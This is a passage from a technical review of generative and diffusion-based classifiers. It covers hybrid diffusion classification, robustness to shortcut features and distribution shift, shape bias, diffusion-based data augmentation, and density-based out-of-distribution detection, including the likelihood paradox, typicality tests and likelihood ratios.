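### Sending only uncertain inputs to the density

Another way to save computation is to let a fast network classify most inputs and use the diffusion classifier only for doubtful ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Enhancing Discriminative Models via Diffusion Techniques*, built such a hybrid for ImageNet. It works in four steps:

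1. Record the network's confidence on each training image it classifies correctly, and set a threshold near the bottom of that range, usually at the 5th percentile.
2. Accept the network's answer for any new image whose confidence is above the threshold.
3. For the rest, take the network's five most probable classes and compare them with Stable Diffusion at 30 noise levels.
4. Repeat the comparison five times and take a vote.

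For each candidate class, the method multiplies the noise prediction for that class by 1.1 and subtracts 0.1 times the prediction for a text that lists the other four classes. It outputs the class whose combined prediction has the smallest error.

The hybrid raised the accuracy of all 17 networks tested, by 0.19 to 3.27 points, and the weaker networks generally gained more. ResNet-50 improved from 76.15% to 77.66%. The threshold is essential, because using the diffusion model to choose among the top five classes for every image lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 64.39%.

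With the threshold, a simpler version without the second text or the vote passed 8,072 of 50,000 validation images to the diffusion model, which corrected 1,638 of the network's errors and made 1,101 of its correct answers wrong. Without a threshold, the diffusion model corrected 3,621 errors and made 9,498 correct answers wrong. The researchers compared thresholds on these same validation images, so the reported gains may be slightly overstated.

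They also replaced the diffusion model with a second discriminative network. A CLIP-based network that is 85.21% accurate on its own raised ResNet-50's accuracy only to 77.04%, while Stable Diffusion raised it to 77.40% without the vote. This suggests that the density makes different mistakes from ResNet-50 and so is more useful to combine with it. But using the CLIP-based network alone for every image would be far more accurate than either hybrid.

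The published running times are hard to believe. Processing the validation set took 0.209 hours with ResNet-50 alone and 0.252 hours with the hybrid, a difference of about 155 seconds. With 8,072 images, five classes, 30 noise levels and two texts, even a single vote requires 2.4 million evaluations of Stable Diffusion. To finish in 155 seconds, one GPU would have to run more than 15,000 evaluations a second. The far smaller CIFAR-10 model of Chen and colleagues ran at about 1,000 a second.

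It is safer to estimate the average time per image from the share of images that the threshold sends to the diffusion classifier. If 16% of images went to a diffusion classifier that takes 9.76 seconds, the average would be about 1.6 seconds. That is a sixth of the time needed to run the diffusion classifier on every image, but 160 times what the network takes alone.

Li, Wang and colleagues did not test the hybrid against adversarial attacks, and its design makes it easy to attack. If an attack makes the fast network confident in a wrong class, which is easy to do with ordinary networks, the image stays above the threshold and is not passed to the diffusion classifier. Even below the threshold, an attack succeeds if it pushes the correct class out of the top five.

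An adversarially trained first network would be harder to fool into a confident error, but an attacker could still try either that or fooling the diffusion classifier on an image that the first network classifies with low confidence. A fair test has to try both attacks. Attackers could also submit many ambiguous images to use up computing time.

### Which use suits which conditions

| Conditions | Use of the density | Main reason or caution |
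|---|---|---|
| Known type of attack, many predictions | Generate images for adversarial training | Fast to run and testable with standard attacks |
| Several possible types of attack, few predictions | Diffusion classifier with likelihood maximisation | Needs new attacks designed for the particular system |
| Few features, an accurate density, similar spread in all classes | Predict with Bayes' rule | The optimal rule can be robust without further training |
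| Accurate density, but one class much more tightly clustered than another | Draw samples for adversarial training | Bayes' rule is fragile even with the true density |
| Density that classifies held-out data poorly | Relabel training points, with a low weight on the density's labels | Real labels limit the damage from a bad fit |
| No attacker, but many low-confidence predictions | Send uncertain inputs to a diffusion classifier | Small gains, and first worth comparing with a better network |

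## Shortcut features and shifted data

Even without an attacker, a classifier can fail if it relies on a feature that accompanied the class in the training data but no longer does in use. Suppose a network has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and in its training photographs 95% of the waterbirds are over water and 95% of the landbirds are over land. A network that uses only the background classifies 95% of such photographs correctly, but it labels every duck in a forest as a landbird. The background is called a shortcut, or spurious feature, and the bird's appearance is the core feature.

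Average accuracy hides this failure because ducks in forests are rare. Researchers therefore divide the test images into groups by class and shortcut, and report the accuracy in the worst group. A network that uses only the background has a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

### How the loss affects what a model learns

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) argues that the usual discriminative loss, −log p(y|x), encourages shortcuts. Once the background alone gives the right class a probability of 0.99, the loss on a typical photograph is only 0.01. Its gradient with respect to the class score is equally small, so these photographs hardly change the network. Most of the remaining loss comes from the few photographs of ducks in forests, which a large network can memorise one by one without learning what ducks look like.

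A generative classifier minimises −log p(x|y), which depends on how well the model predicts the whole image. Modelling the water correctly doesn't reduce the loss from the bird, so the model has to learn both. Bayes' rule then weighs each feature by how strongly it indicates the class. With an accurate density, the background in the bird example adds only ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 to the log odds, which a clear view of the bird can easily outweigh.

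Li and colleagues checked the argument on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. In a discriminative model, the gradients from typical comments soon vanished, and those from a minority group (toxic comments about Black people) started high and then decayed. In a generative model, the gradients were about the same size for both groups and grew slightly during training.

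However, a model can learn a feature and still give it the wrong weight. If it treats ten patches of water as ten independent pieces of evidence, the background adds 29 to the log odds instead of 2.9 and may outweigh the bird. Fetaya and colleagues found that the label accounts for a tiny part of the likelihood of an image, so likelihood training does little to correct such errors.

### A Gaussian example

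To find out when each approach works better, Li and colleagues used artificial data with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The core feature is Gaussian with mean y and standard deviation σ. The shortcut feature equals yB in 90% of cases and −yB in the rest, where B sets its size. About a thousand other features are noise. They compared logistic regression, a discriminative classifier, with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a generative classifier that fits a Gaussian to each class, with the same covariance for both, and applies Bayes' rule.

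At σ = 0.15, the core feature alone separates the classes perfectly. LDA and logistic regression were about equally accurate on data like the training data, but LDA was much better on the minority group, where the shortcut points to the wrong class. LDA put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands.

The difference comes from how logistic regression chooses among the many boundaries that fit the training data. Without regularisation, it tends towards the smallest weights that classify every example by a fixed margin. With 1,024 noise features of variance 0.36, the noise in one example has a squared length of about 369, and the noise in different examples points in nearly perpendicular directions. Memorising one example by its noise therefore takes a squared weight of about 1/369, and memorising all 32 takes about 0.09,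 while using the core feature takes about 1. If B is large, the shortcut also needs only a small weight to have a large effect.

When Li and colleagues raised σ to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both kinds of data. A calculation for unlimited data shows why. A core feature at its mean adds 2/σ² to the log odds, which is 89 at σ = 0.15 but only 5.6 at σ = 0.6. The shortcut should add ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, but LDA adds 4.4 because it fits a bell curve to a feature that takes only two values. This error is harmless at σ = 0.15, but at σ = 0.6 it leaves LDA with 63% accuracy on the minority group, compared with 84% for logistic regression.

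They also varied the shortcut's strength, B, and the amount of noise, with 32 training examples. With strong noise, which makes memorising easy, LDA did better on both familiar data and the minority group. With weak noise, logistic regression did better on both. At intermediate noise levels, if the shortcut was strong enough, logistic regression did better on familiar data and LDA on the minority group. A generative classifier is therefore most useful when the core feature is reliable and the discriminative classifier has plenty of irrelevant detail to memorise.

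### Results on five benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on four image datasets and one text dataset. For images, they trained a diffusion classifier from scratch. For text, they trained an autoregressive transformer with the label as the first token, and predicted the label that made each comment most probable.

The baselines were standard discriminative training and three remedies for shortcuts. One remedy trains a second network on examples that are hard for a deliberately biased first network, another repeats examples with a high loss, and the third balances the classes. The researchers tuned every method on data like the training data and gave none of them information about the shortcut. The table gives accuracy in percent and shows the best of the three remedies for each dataset.

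| Dataset and test | Standard | Best remedy | Generative | Standard, familiar data | Generative, familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 | 88.8 | 96.8 |
| CelebA hair colour, worst group | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 92.4 | 91.2 |
| Camelyon tissue slides, new hospital | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 | 95.2 | 98.3 |
| FMoW satellite images, later years, worst region | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 | 51.1 | 62.8 |
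| CivilComments, worst group | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 90.6 | 79.8 |

The generative classifier did best on every shift, with a lead over the best remedy that ranged from half a point on CelebA to 46.5 points on Waterbirds. On CivilComments data like its training data, however, it was 10.8 points less accurate than a classifier trained the standard way.

A classifier has effective robustness if it does better on shifted data than other classifiers with the same accuracy on familiar data. Li and colleagues found that generative classifiers had effective robustness on CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers followed the same trend as the discriminative ones, so their higher accuracy on shifted data is about what one would expect from their higher accuracy on familiar data.

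The image comparison gives the generative side two advantages. The diffusion model has 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the smallest baseline network, but using larger baseline networks did not close the performance gap. The diffusion model also worked on images compressed by an encoder pretrained on other data. Replacing this encoder with a linear one fitted to each dataset lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%, but raised accuracy on Camelyon from 90.8% to 93.8%. The pretrained encoder may explain over a third of the lead on Waterbirds, but not the overall result.

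The same transformer was trained on CivilComments in three ways. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when it learned only p(y|x), the probability of the label given the text, 35.4% when it also learned p(x), the density of the text, and 61.4% when it learned p(x|y), the density of the text given the label. Learning to model the text therefore improved worst-group accuracy only when the model used the learned density to classify.

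### Shape, texture and human errors

Networks also tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. If an image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, most networks label it an elephant and most people call it a cat. A classifier's shape bias is the number of such images it labels by shape, divided by the number it labels by either shape or texture.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned three text-to-image models into classifiers and tested them on 17 sets of distorted or restyled images. They compared the models' answers with those of 90 people using error consistency, which measures how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong, relative to what chance would predict from their accuracies. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance. If a model and a person are both 80% accurate and make errors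 independently, they are both right or both wrong on 68% of images. If they actually agree on 78%, their error consistency is (0.78 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.31.

Imagen, one of the three models, had the highest shape bias and error consistency reported up to then. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) noted that the Imagen classifier first shrinks every image to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes much of the fine texture. They blurred the test images for OpenCLIP, a discriminative model trained to match images with captions, and changed nothing else.

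| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen, generative | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion, generative | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti, generative | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B, discriminative | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| OpenCLIP, discriminative | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP with blurred images | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

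Blurring the images made OpenCLIP's errors more human-like than Imagen's. Wolff and colleagues chose the amount of blur using the benchmark, which slightly inflates the result, but shrinking the images to Imagen's resolution also gave a score of 0.35. Imagen's human-like errors are therefore weak evidence for a benefit from generative training.

Low resolution doesn't explain the shape bias of the other two generative models as easily. Stable Diffusion received images of 512 × 512 pixels and Parti 256 × 256, and both labelled more than 90% of the images by shape. Greater shape bias also doesn't guarantee robustness. When Jaini and colleagues trained and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with diffusion-style noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but its accuracy across the 17 datasets fell from 56% to 43%.

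The models in all these comparisons differ in architecture and training data as well as in objective. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* avoids this problem by training 11 joint energy-based models that differ only in the relative weight of log p(x) and log p(y|x). The researchers compared them with people on six benchmarks, including shape bias and errors on distorted images. The most human-like model always used a mixture of the two objectives, often in roughly equal parts. Generative training therefore seems to make models more human-like, but only in combination with discriminative training.

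Pretrained diffusion classifiers can also rely heavily on backgrounds. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compares a classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2 with an OpenCLIP model that uses the same text encoder. When the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs were changed, the diffusion classifier lost far more accuracy. Li and colleagues found the opposite on Waterbirds, although their models learned from labelled birds and Stable Diffusion learned from captioned web images. Diffusion classifiers add up the noise-prediction error over the whole image, so a large background can outweigh a small object if the model's estimates for the background depend too much on the class.

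### Generating training data without the shortcut

An engineer could instead use a generative model to remove the shortcut from the training data. This requires choosing the background as well as the class, because samples from an accurate p(x|y) would reproduce the shortcut, with 95% of the generated waterbirds again over water. If the training set has 950 waterbirds over water and 50 over land, adding 900 generated waterbirds over land balances them. After the same correction for landbirds, the background no longer predicts the class, so an ordinary network gains nothing by relying on it.

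Balancing works only for shortcuts that the engineer knows about, whereas the generative classifiers of Li and colleagues did not require that knowledge. The generator must also be able to produce the rare combination. A model trained on the same data has only 50 examples of waterbirds over land to learn from. A text-to-image model trained on web images has much more data to learn from, and Jaini and colleagues note that such models can easily generate cows on beaches.

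The generated images still need checking. Fathi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2 to reconstruct a picture of a table and a round clock from a prompt for a square table and another object. The clock took on square shapes, while the table hardly changed. In a training set, the label of an image like this wouldn't match its content.

*DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) reviews earlier attempts to improve ordinary classifiers with generated images. Images from Imagen improved ImageNet classification, but another study found no benefit from a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet. The gain from Imagen may therefore come partly from its extra training data. In adversarial training, by contrast, a generator trained only on the classifier's own training set helps considerably.

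DiffAug needs no extra data and no complete generated images. It changes each training image in two steps:

1. Pick a random noise level and add that much Gaussian noise to the image.
2. Remove the noise with a single application of the diffusion model, and train the classifier on the result with the original label.

After light noise, the denoised image closely resembles the original. After heavy noise, it is a blurry average of many possible images, and a dog may come out looking like a building. This is the manifold intrusion that also affects mixup, but Sastry and colleagues argue that it does less harm here because the images most likely to have a wrong label also look the worst. The classifier can therefore learn to be less confident about blurry images without losing confidence in clear ones. Denoising in many steps would produce a sharp building labelled "dog", with no blur to indicate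 that the label might be wrong.

DiffAug was tested on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the ImageNet test images. The table gives accuracy in percent at the highest severity. AugMix and DeepAugment are strong augmentation methods that don't use diffusion models.

| Network | Corrupted | Corrupted, with DiffAug | Clean | Clean, with DiffAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
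| ResNet-50 | 17.87 | 20.87 | 76.15 | 75.95 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment | 39.52 | 41.24 | 75.81 | 75.66 |
| ViT-B/16 | 50.75 | 52.78 | 83.71 | 83.59 |

DiffAug's gains are small but consistent, and clean accuracy hardly changes. AugMix and DeepAugment together improve ResNet-50 far more than DiffAug does, so DiffAug is more useful as an addition to them than as a replacement. Training with DiffAug brings only slight gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, which test other kinds of shift.

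DiffAug also seems unlikely to help with shortcuts like those in Waterbirds. Adding light noise and then denoising preserves both the bird and the background, while heavy noise destroys both, so the background predicts the class as well as before.

### Conflicting results on text

Generative text classifiers have a longer record of doing well with little data. *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) found that generative recurrent networks, an older architecture, were more accurate than discriminative ones on small samples. Kasa and colleagues found the same for large transformers in their 2025 comparison, which covered 2,835 training runs on samples ranging from 128 examples to the full datasets.

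Their results on noise and calibration are less favourable to generative classifiers. When they replaced random words instead of deleting them, the twelve-layer text diffusion model lost a tenth of its score once 35.6% of words were replaced. The discriminative encoder lost as much at 32.2%, and the autoregressive generative model at 28.9%. Among six-layer models, the encoder did best. The encoder was also well calibrated at every sample size on the dataset they examined most closely, whereas the diffusion model gave all-or-nothing predictions instead of usable probabilities.

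Random word changes are not shortcuts, so these results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues. *Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, does contradict them. Presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, it argues that earlier evidence doesn't separate the effect of a generative objective from the effects of architecture, size and fitting method. It objects in particular to comparing LDA, which has an exact solution, with logistic regression, which is fitted step by step.

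Their controlled experiment uses Gaussian data similar to Li and colleagues', again with a shortcut that is right 90% of the time. The discriminative network has 17,410 parameters and the generative one, MADE, has 18,440. The two networks have the same depth and width, and the researchers trained them with the same optimiser and stopping rule. The discriminative network had better overall and worst-group accuracy at every sample size. A similar comparison between two small transformers gave the same ranking.

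This design matches the two networks in size but not in how well they can fit the data. MADE predicts each feature with a single bell curve, given the class and the earlier features, but within a class the shortcut has two peaks, one for the 90% of examples where it agrees with the label and one for the rest. MADE therefore misfits the shortcut, much as LDA does. Adding noise features also reduced MADE to nearly random guessing, although noise has the same distribution in both classes and should cancel in Bayes' rule. The experiment shows that a poor density can make a generative classifier rely on shortcuts. Repeating it with a model that can represent two peaks would test whether a good density does too.

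They then tested pretrained language models on film reviews. They had a language model rewrite most positive training reviews in youth slang and most negative ones in Shakespearean English, and assigned the styles at random in the test set. When style matched sentiment in 90% of training reviews, worst-group accuracy was near zero for GPT-2, a generative model, and about 27% for BERT, a discriminative encoder. Both are well below the 50% expected from guessing, so both models relied heavily on style. The researchers acknowledge that the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, and they used only one random seed for the language experiments.

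Their last test uses CivilComments, where their results can be compared with those of Li and colleagues. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. "Label first" is the generative classifier, which scores the whole comment under each label. "Label last" is GPT-2 trained to predict the comment and then its label, so it reads the comment once and outputs p(y|x).

| Model | 3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
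|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38.1 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-2, label first | 0.0 | 27.1 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| GPT-2, label last | 3.8 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 40.6 |

The model that scored 0.0% probably learned nothing useful, since its overall accuracy and F1 score are what a classifier would get by calling every comment non-toxic. Its 0.0% is therefore not evidence of a shortcut. The larger models are more informative, and they reverse the ranking that Li and colleagues found. In the earlier paper, a transformer scored 61.4% with the label first and 35.4% with the label last. Here the 120-million-parameter model scored 36.7% with the label first and 54.0% with it last. Architecture can't explain the reversal, because each paper compared the two label positions within one type of autoregressive transformer.

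Part of the explanation may be how readily each classifier flags a comment as toxic. About 89% of the comments are non-toxic, so a classifier that flagged nothing would be about 89% accurate. The generative classifier of Li and colleagues was only 79.8% accurate overall, so it must have flagged more harmless comments than toxic ones. Flagging so many comments raises accuracy on the groups of toxic comments, which are often the worst groups. The 120-million-parameter generative model in the 2026 paper was 90.0% accurate overall, so it probably flagged far fewer. Adjusting every classifier to flag the same share of comments before comparing accuracy on the worst groups would separate this effect from reliance on shortcuts.

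## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network that only distinguishes animals and vehicles has no correct label for a house number, though it does have one for a duck in a forest. The obvious way to detect inputs with no correct label is to reject any input whose density p(x) falls below a threshold that nearly all held-out inputs from the training source exceed. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994, and deep Bayes later used it.

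### House numbers with a higher density than photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that Glow, a normalising flow, gave unfamiliar images a higher density than new images of the kind it was trained on. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured how many bits it needed to encode an image, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs took 3.46 bits per pixel value on average, while house numbers from the SVHN dataset, which was not used in training, took only 2.39. Over the 3,072 values of an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so an average house number has roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of an average photograph.

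An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder had the same problem. A Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, also gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothes. Researchers call this effect the likelihood paradox. It isn't symmetric, since a Glow trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than house numbers.

Researchers usually measure detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.083 when Glow's density is used to detect SVHN images as unfamiliar and CIFAR-10 is the familiar data. The rule treats low density as suspicious. Reversing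 it would fix this case but fail on others, such as random noise, which the original rule detects perfectly.

### Typicality, simplicity and bad fits

One explanation is that a high density doesn't make an input likely to occur. Probability is density multiplied by volume, and in many dimensions the volume can matter more.

In a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the log density at distance r from the origin is −r²/2 plus a constant, so the origin is the densest point. Yet samples almost never fall near it. A sample's squared distance is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so a typical sample has r² ≈ 1,000 and a log density about 500 nats below the origin's. Samples lie about 31.6 from the origin, give or take 0.7, and the chance of landing within half that distance is below 10⁻¹³⁸. This is because halving the radius of a ball in 1,000 dimensions divides its volume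 by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which far outweighs the higher density inside.

Samples concentrate in a region called the typical set, where the log density is close to its average. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that house numbers, like the origin in this example, have high density but lie outside the typical set. In support, they note that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything resembling a house number.

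Serrà and colleagues attribute the high densities to the simplicity of the images instead. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave the highest density to images of a single colour, followed by handwritten characters and digits, and the lowest to random noise. When they averaged noise images over larger and larger blocks of pixels, the density rose steadily. Across all their datasets, losslessly compressed image size correlated with log density at −0.90 or stronger. Compressed size alone had an AUROC of 0.077 on house numbers, so Glow's density was barely more informative than file size for detecting these unfamiliar images.

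Part of the effect arises because pixel values vary less in SVHN than in CIFAR-10, while their averages are similar. A Gaussian fitted to one dataset gives higher average density to data with the same mean and a smaller variance, because those data lie closer to its peak. With the variances that Nalisnick and colleagues published in 2018, a model that treated every pixel as independent would give SVHN an average log-likelihood about 270 nats per image higher than CIFAR-10. Glow's gap is about 2,290 nats, so most of it must come from how pixels relate to their neighbours.

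The model may also be wrong. If data form two narrow clusters at −1 and 1, the best-fitting single Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its density peaks at 0, where there are no data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) uses a similar example to argue that we should expect the paradox from a misspecified model.

Some direct evidence points to a bad fit. Glow should map its training images to Gaussian vectors of length about 55.4. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, found average lengths between 42 and 54 for CIFAR-10, SVHN and celebrity faces, all outside the thin shell where samples concentrate. But *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes a generalised typicality test that works well with existing models, so failures of the simple threshold do not clearly prove that the density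 is bad. The explanations can all be partly right, and each has led to its own correction.

### Comparing two densities

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the observation that most of an image's log density comes from its background. On Fashion-MNIST, the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the log density. They therefore train a second model on corrupted copies of the training images, in which each pixel has a 10–30% chance of changing to a random value. The corruption destroys the objects but keeps the general statistics. The score is

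LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p₀ is the second, or background, model. If both models describe the background equally well, it cancels, and a low score means that x lacks the structure particular to the training data. This raised AUROC from 0.095 to 0.93 for house numbers and from 0.089 to 0.994 for digits against clothing.

They also built a more realistic test from bacterial DNA. The model learned from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and had to flag sequences from 60 classes discovered after the start of 2016. The raw density depended heavily on how many of the letters were G or C, and its AUROC was 0.626. The ratio's AUROC was 0.755, the best of the methods they tried but far from reliable.

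The amount of corruption was chosen using a separate set of unfamiliar inputs. The method doesn't need such a set, since tuning on artificially corrupted clothing images alone gave 0.958 on digits.

Serrà and colleagues replace the background model with a lossless image compressor:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

The score is the image's size under the model minus L(x), its compressed size, both in bits per pixel value. A high score suggests an unfamiliar input. Suppose a house number takes 2.4 bits under a model of photographs and 2.0 bits as a compressed file, while a photograph takes 3.5 and 4.2. Their scores are 0.4 and −0.7. The house number now looks unfamiliar because a general-purpose compressor encodes it in fewer bits than the model does. This score is also a likelihood ratio, since a compressor implicitly assigns each image a probability of 2^(−size in bits).

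With this correction, Glow's AUROC on house numbers rose to 0.950. But the score can depend heavily on the compressor. For digits against clothing, the same Glow model scored 0.997 with one compressor, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

Results on similar-looking images were weaker, with an AUROC of 0.736 for CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other classes. Even that figure overstates how well the method detects unfamiliar inputs, because Serrà and colleagues used the model's own training images as the familiar ones. New CIFAR-10 images got an AUROC of 0.618 against those training images, when the ideal is 0.5, so some of the apparent detection comes from the difference between images the model was fitted to and images it wasn't.

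### Testing for typicality and disagreement

If typicality is the problem, an input with too high a density is as suspicious as one with too low a density. The test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 takes a batch of M inputs and rejects it if

| (1/M) Σ (−log p(xₘ)) − H | > ε,

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. They set ε by resampling held-out data so that about 1% of familiar batches fail. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the origin differs from the average by 500 nats and an ordinary sample by about 22, so the test easily rejects the origin.

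With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test detected 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten. It detected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the test could not detect CIFAR-10 at all, because the log densities of the two datasets were centred on nearly the same value.

A deployed classifier also rarely receives ten inputs known to come from one source. On single images, Serrà and colleagues found that a two-sided test of this kind had an AUROC of 0.845 for house numbers but 0.458 for faces, which is worse than guessing. (Their comparison with other methods lists 0.420 for the typicality test on house numbers. That appears to be the 42% detection rate entered as an AUROC.)

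Choi and colleagues train five models and penalise disagreement between them:

WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x),

with both taken over the five models. They reported near-perfect detection of house numbers, and were puzzled by it, since their own toy example shows that the score still falls steadily with distance from the centre of a Gaussian and so shouldn't detect atypical points. Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.146, using autoregressive models instead of Glow, and Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the original result either.

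The score might be so unstable because small differences in training could decide whether the method works. To overcome a lead of 2,290 nats, the variance for house numbers must exceed that for photographs by 2,290, which requires a standard deviation of at least 48 nats between models, or only 0.02 bits per pixel value.

### Reconstruction with a diffusion model

Early detectors based on diffusion models used reconstruction error. They added noise to the input up to level t, removed it with the model to get x̂, and rejected the input if ‖x − x̂‖² was large. The error should be large for unfamiliar inputs, such as an image of a house number given to a model trained on other kinds of photographs.

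When the model removes the noise in one step, the formula for jumping to a noise level gives

‖x − x̂‖² = ((1 − ᾱₜ) / ᾱₜ) · ‖ε − ε̂‖².

The reconstruction error is then the noise-prediction error at one noise level times a constant, so it is one term of the bound on log p(x). It should share the bias towards simple images, because plain surfaces are easy to restore.

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) confirms that image complexity strongly affects the likelihood bound, particularly its terms at low noise. A complexity-corrected ratio performed about as well as other generative detectors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that the uncorrected loss of a modern diffusion transformer could not detect unfamiliar images.

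### What a perfect density leaves open

Better models might fix a poor fit, but Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even the exact density doesn't determine what counts as an anomaly.

Their argument rests on how densities change with the choice of units. If an invertible function f re-encodes the input, the new density is

p(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|,

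where |f′(x)| measures how much f stretches space around x (the Jacobian determinant, in several dimensions). Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it, yet the objects behind the data stay the same. Suppose a sensor's readings follow a Gaussian, and we record each reading's percentile instead. All percentiles are equally common, so the density is constant and no threshold can single out the extreme readings, although no information has been lost.

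Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable re-encoding of the data can give every point almost any chosen density. In two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can also swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests fail in the same way because they also depend on the density.

They illustrate this with an image of 15,625 pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, spread over a cube of colour values with sides of length 10, and about 16 are white, packed into a cube with sides of length 1. A person would call the white pixels anomalies. But the black pixels are about 1,000 times as common and fill 1,000 times the volume, so the densities are equal. (The published formula makes white far rarer than this, but the densities given with it match a share of 1 in 1,001.)

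The likelihood paradox suggests that low density in pixel space often doesn't mean an input is unfamiliar. Pixel values weren't chosen with detection in mind, either to fool a detector or to make density track familiarity.

A ratio of two densities doesn't depend on how the input is encoded, because re-encoding divides both densities by the same factor. Using a ratio also requires deciding what unfamiliar inputs look like. Ren and colleagues represent them with a background model, and Serrà and colleagues use a compressor. Using a threshold on p(x) alone means implicitly assuming that anomalies are spread evenly over pixel space.

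Li and colleagues give an example in which a less accurate density detects unfamiliar inputs better. Familiar readings have mean 0 and unfamiliar ones have mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct density ranks readings by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model whose mean is far too low ranks higher readings as less familiar, which gives an AUROC of 0.921, the best possible in this example. If the unfamiliar readings had mean −2 instead, the same model's AUROC would be 0.079.

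They found the same conflict in real features. They fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class in a ResNet-50's feature space, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix. As they did so, the fit got worse but detection of unfamiliar inputs steadily improved.

### Training on generated outliers

If detection needs an assumption about unfamiliar inputs anyway, an engineer can put that assumption into the training data. The classifier trains on real images as usual and also on outliers, for which the target is an equal probability for each of the K classes:

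L = E_real [ −log p(y|x) ] + α · E_out [ −(1/K) Σ log p(c|x′) ].

With ten classes, the loss on an outlier is 4.06 if the classifier gives one class a probability of 90% and splits the rest equally among the other nine. The loss is lowest, at 2.30, when all ten probabilities are equal. In use, the system rejects inputs whose highest class probability is low, so detection takes no extra computation.

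Kimin Lee and colleagues generated the outliers with a GAN in 2018. The generator's loss has two parts, one favouring images that resemble the training images and the other favouring images to which the classifier gives nearly equal class probabilities. Balancing them produces images at the edge of the training data, where the classifier most needs to learn to make low-confidence predictions. The generator and classifier train together, so the outliers change as the classifier improves.

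Ren and colleagues tested a simpler version of this method that uses randomly corrupted training images as outliers. In distinguishing digits from clothing, it raised AUROC from 0.734 for an ordinary classifier to 0.904. On house numbers, it lowered AUROC from 0.910 to 0.809, which shows that unsuitable outliers can make detection worse than using none.

Another approach creates outliers among a network's features, which have far fewer dimensions than images. VOS, a 2022 method by Xuefeng Du and colleagues, fits a Gaussian to each class's features, draws samples from it, and keeps the least probable ones as outliers. This again uses a class-conditional density to generate training data, but here the improbable samples are useful.

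VOS doesn't ask for equal class probabilities. It trains a small network φ to tell real inputs from outliers by their energy E, the quantity that JEM also uses. *BOOD* (2025) keeps this loss:

L_OOD = E_real [ −log s(φ(E(x))) ] + E_out [ −log(1 − s(φ(E(x′)))) ],

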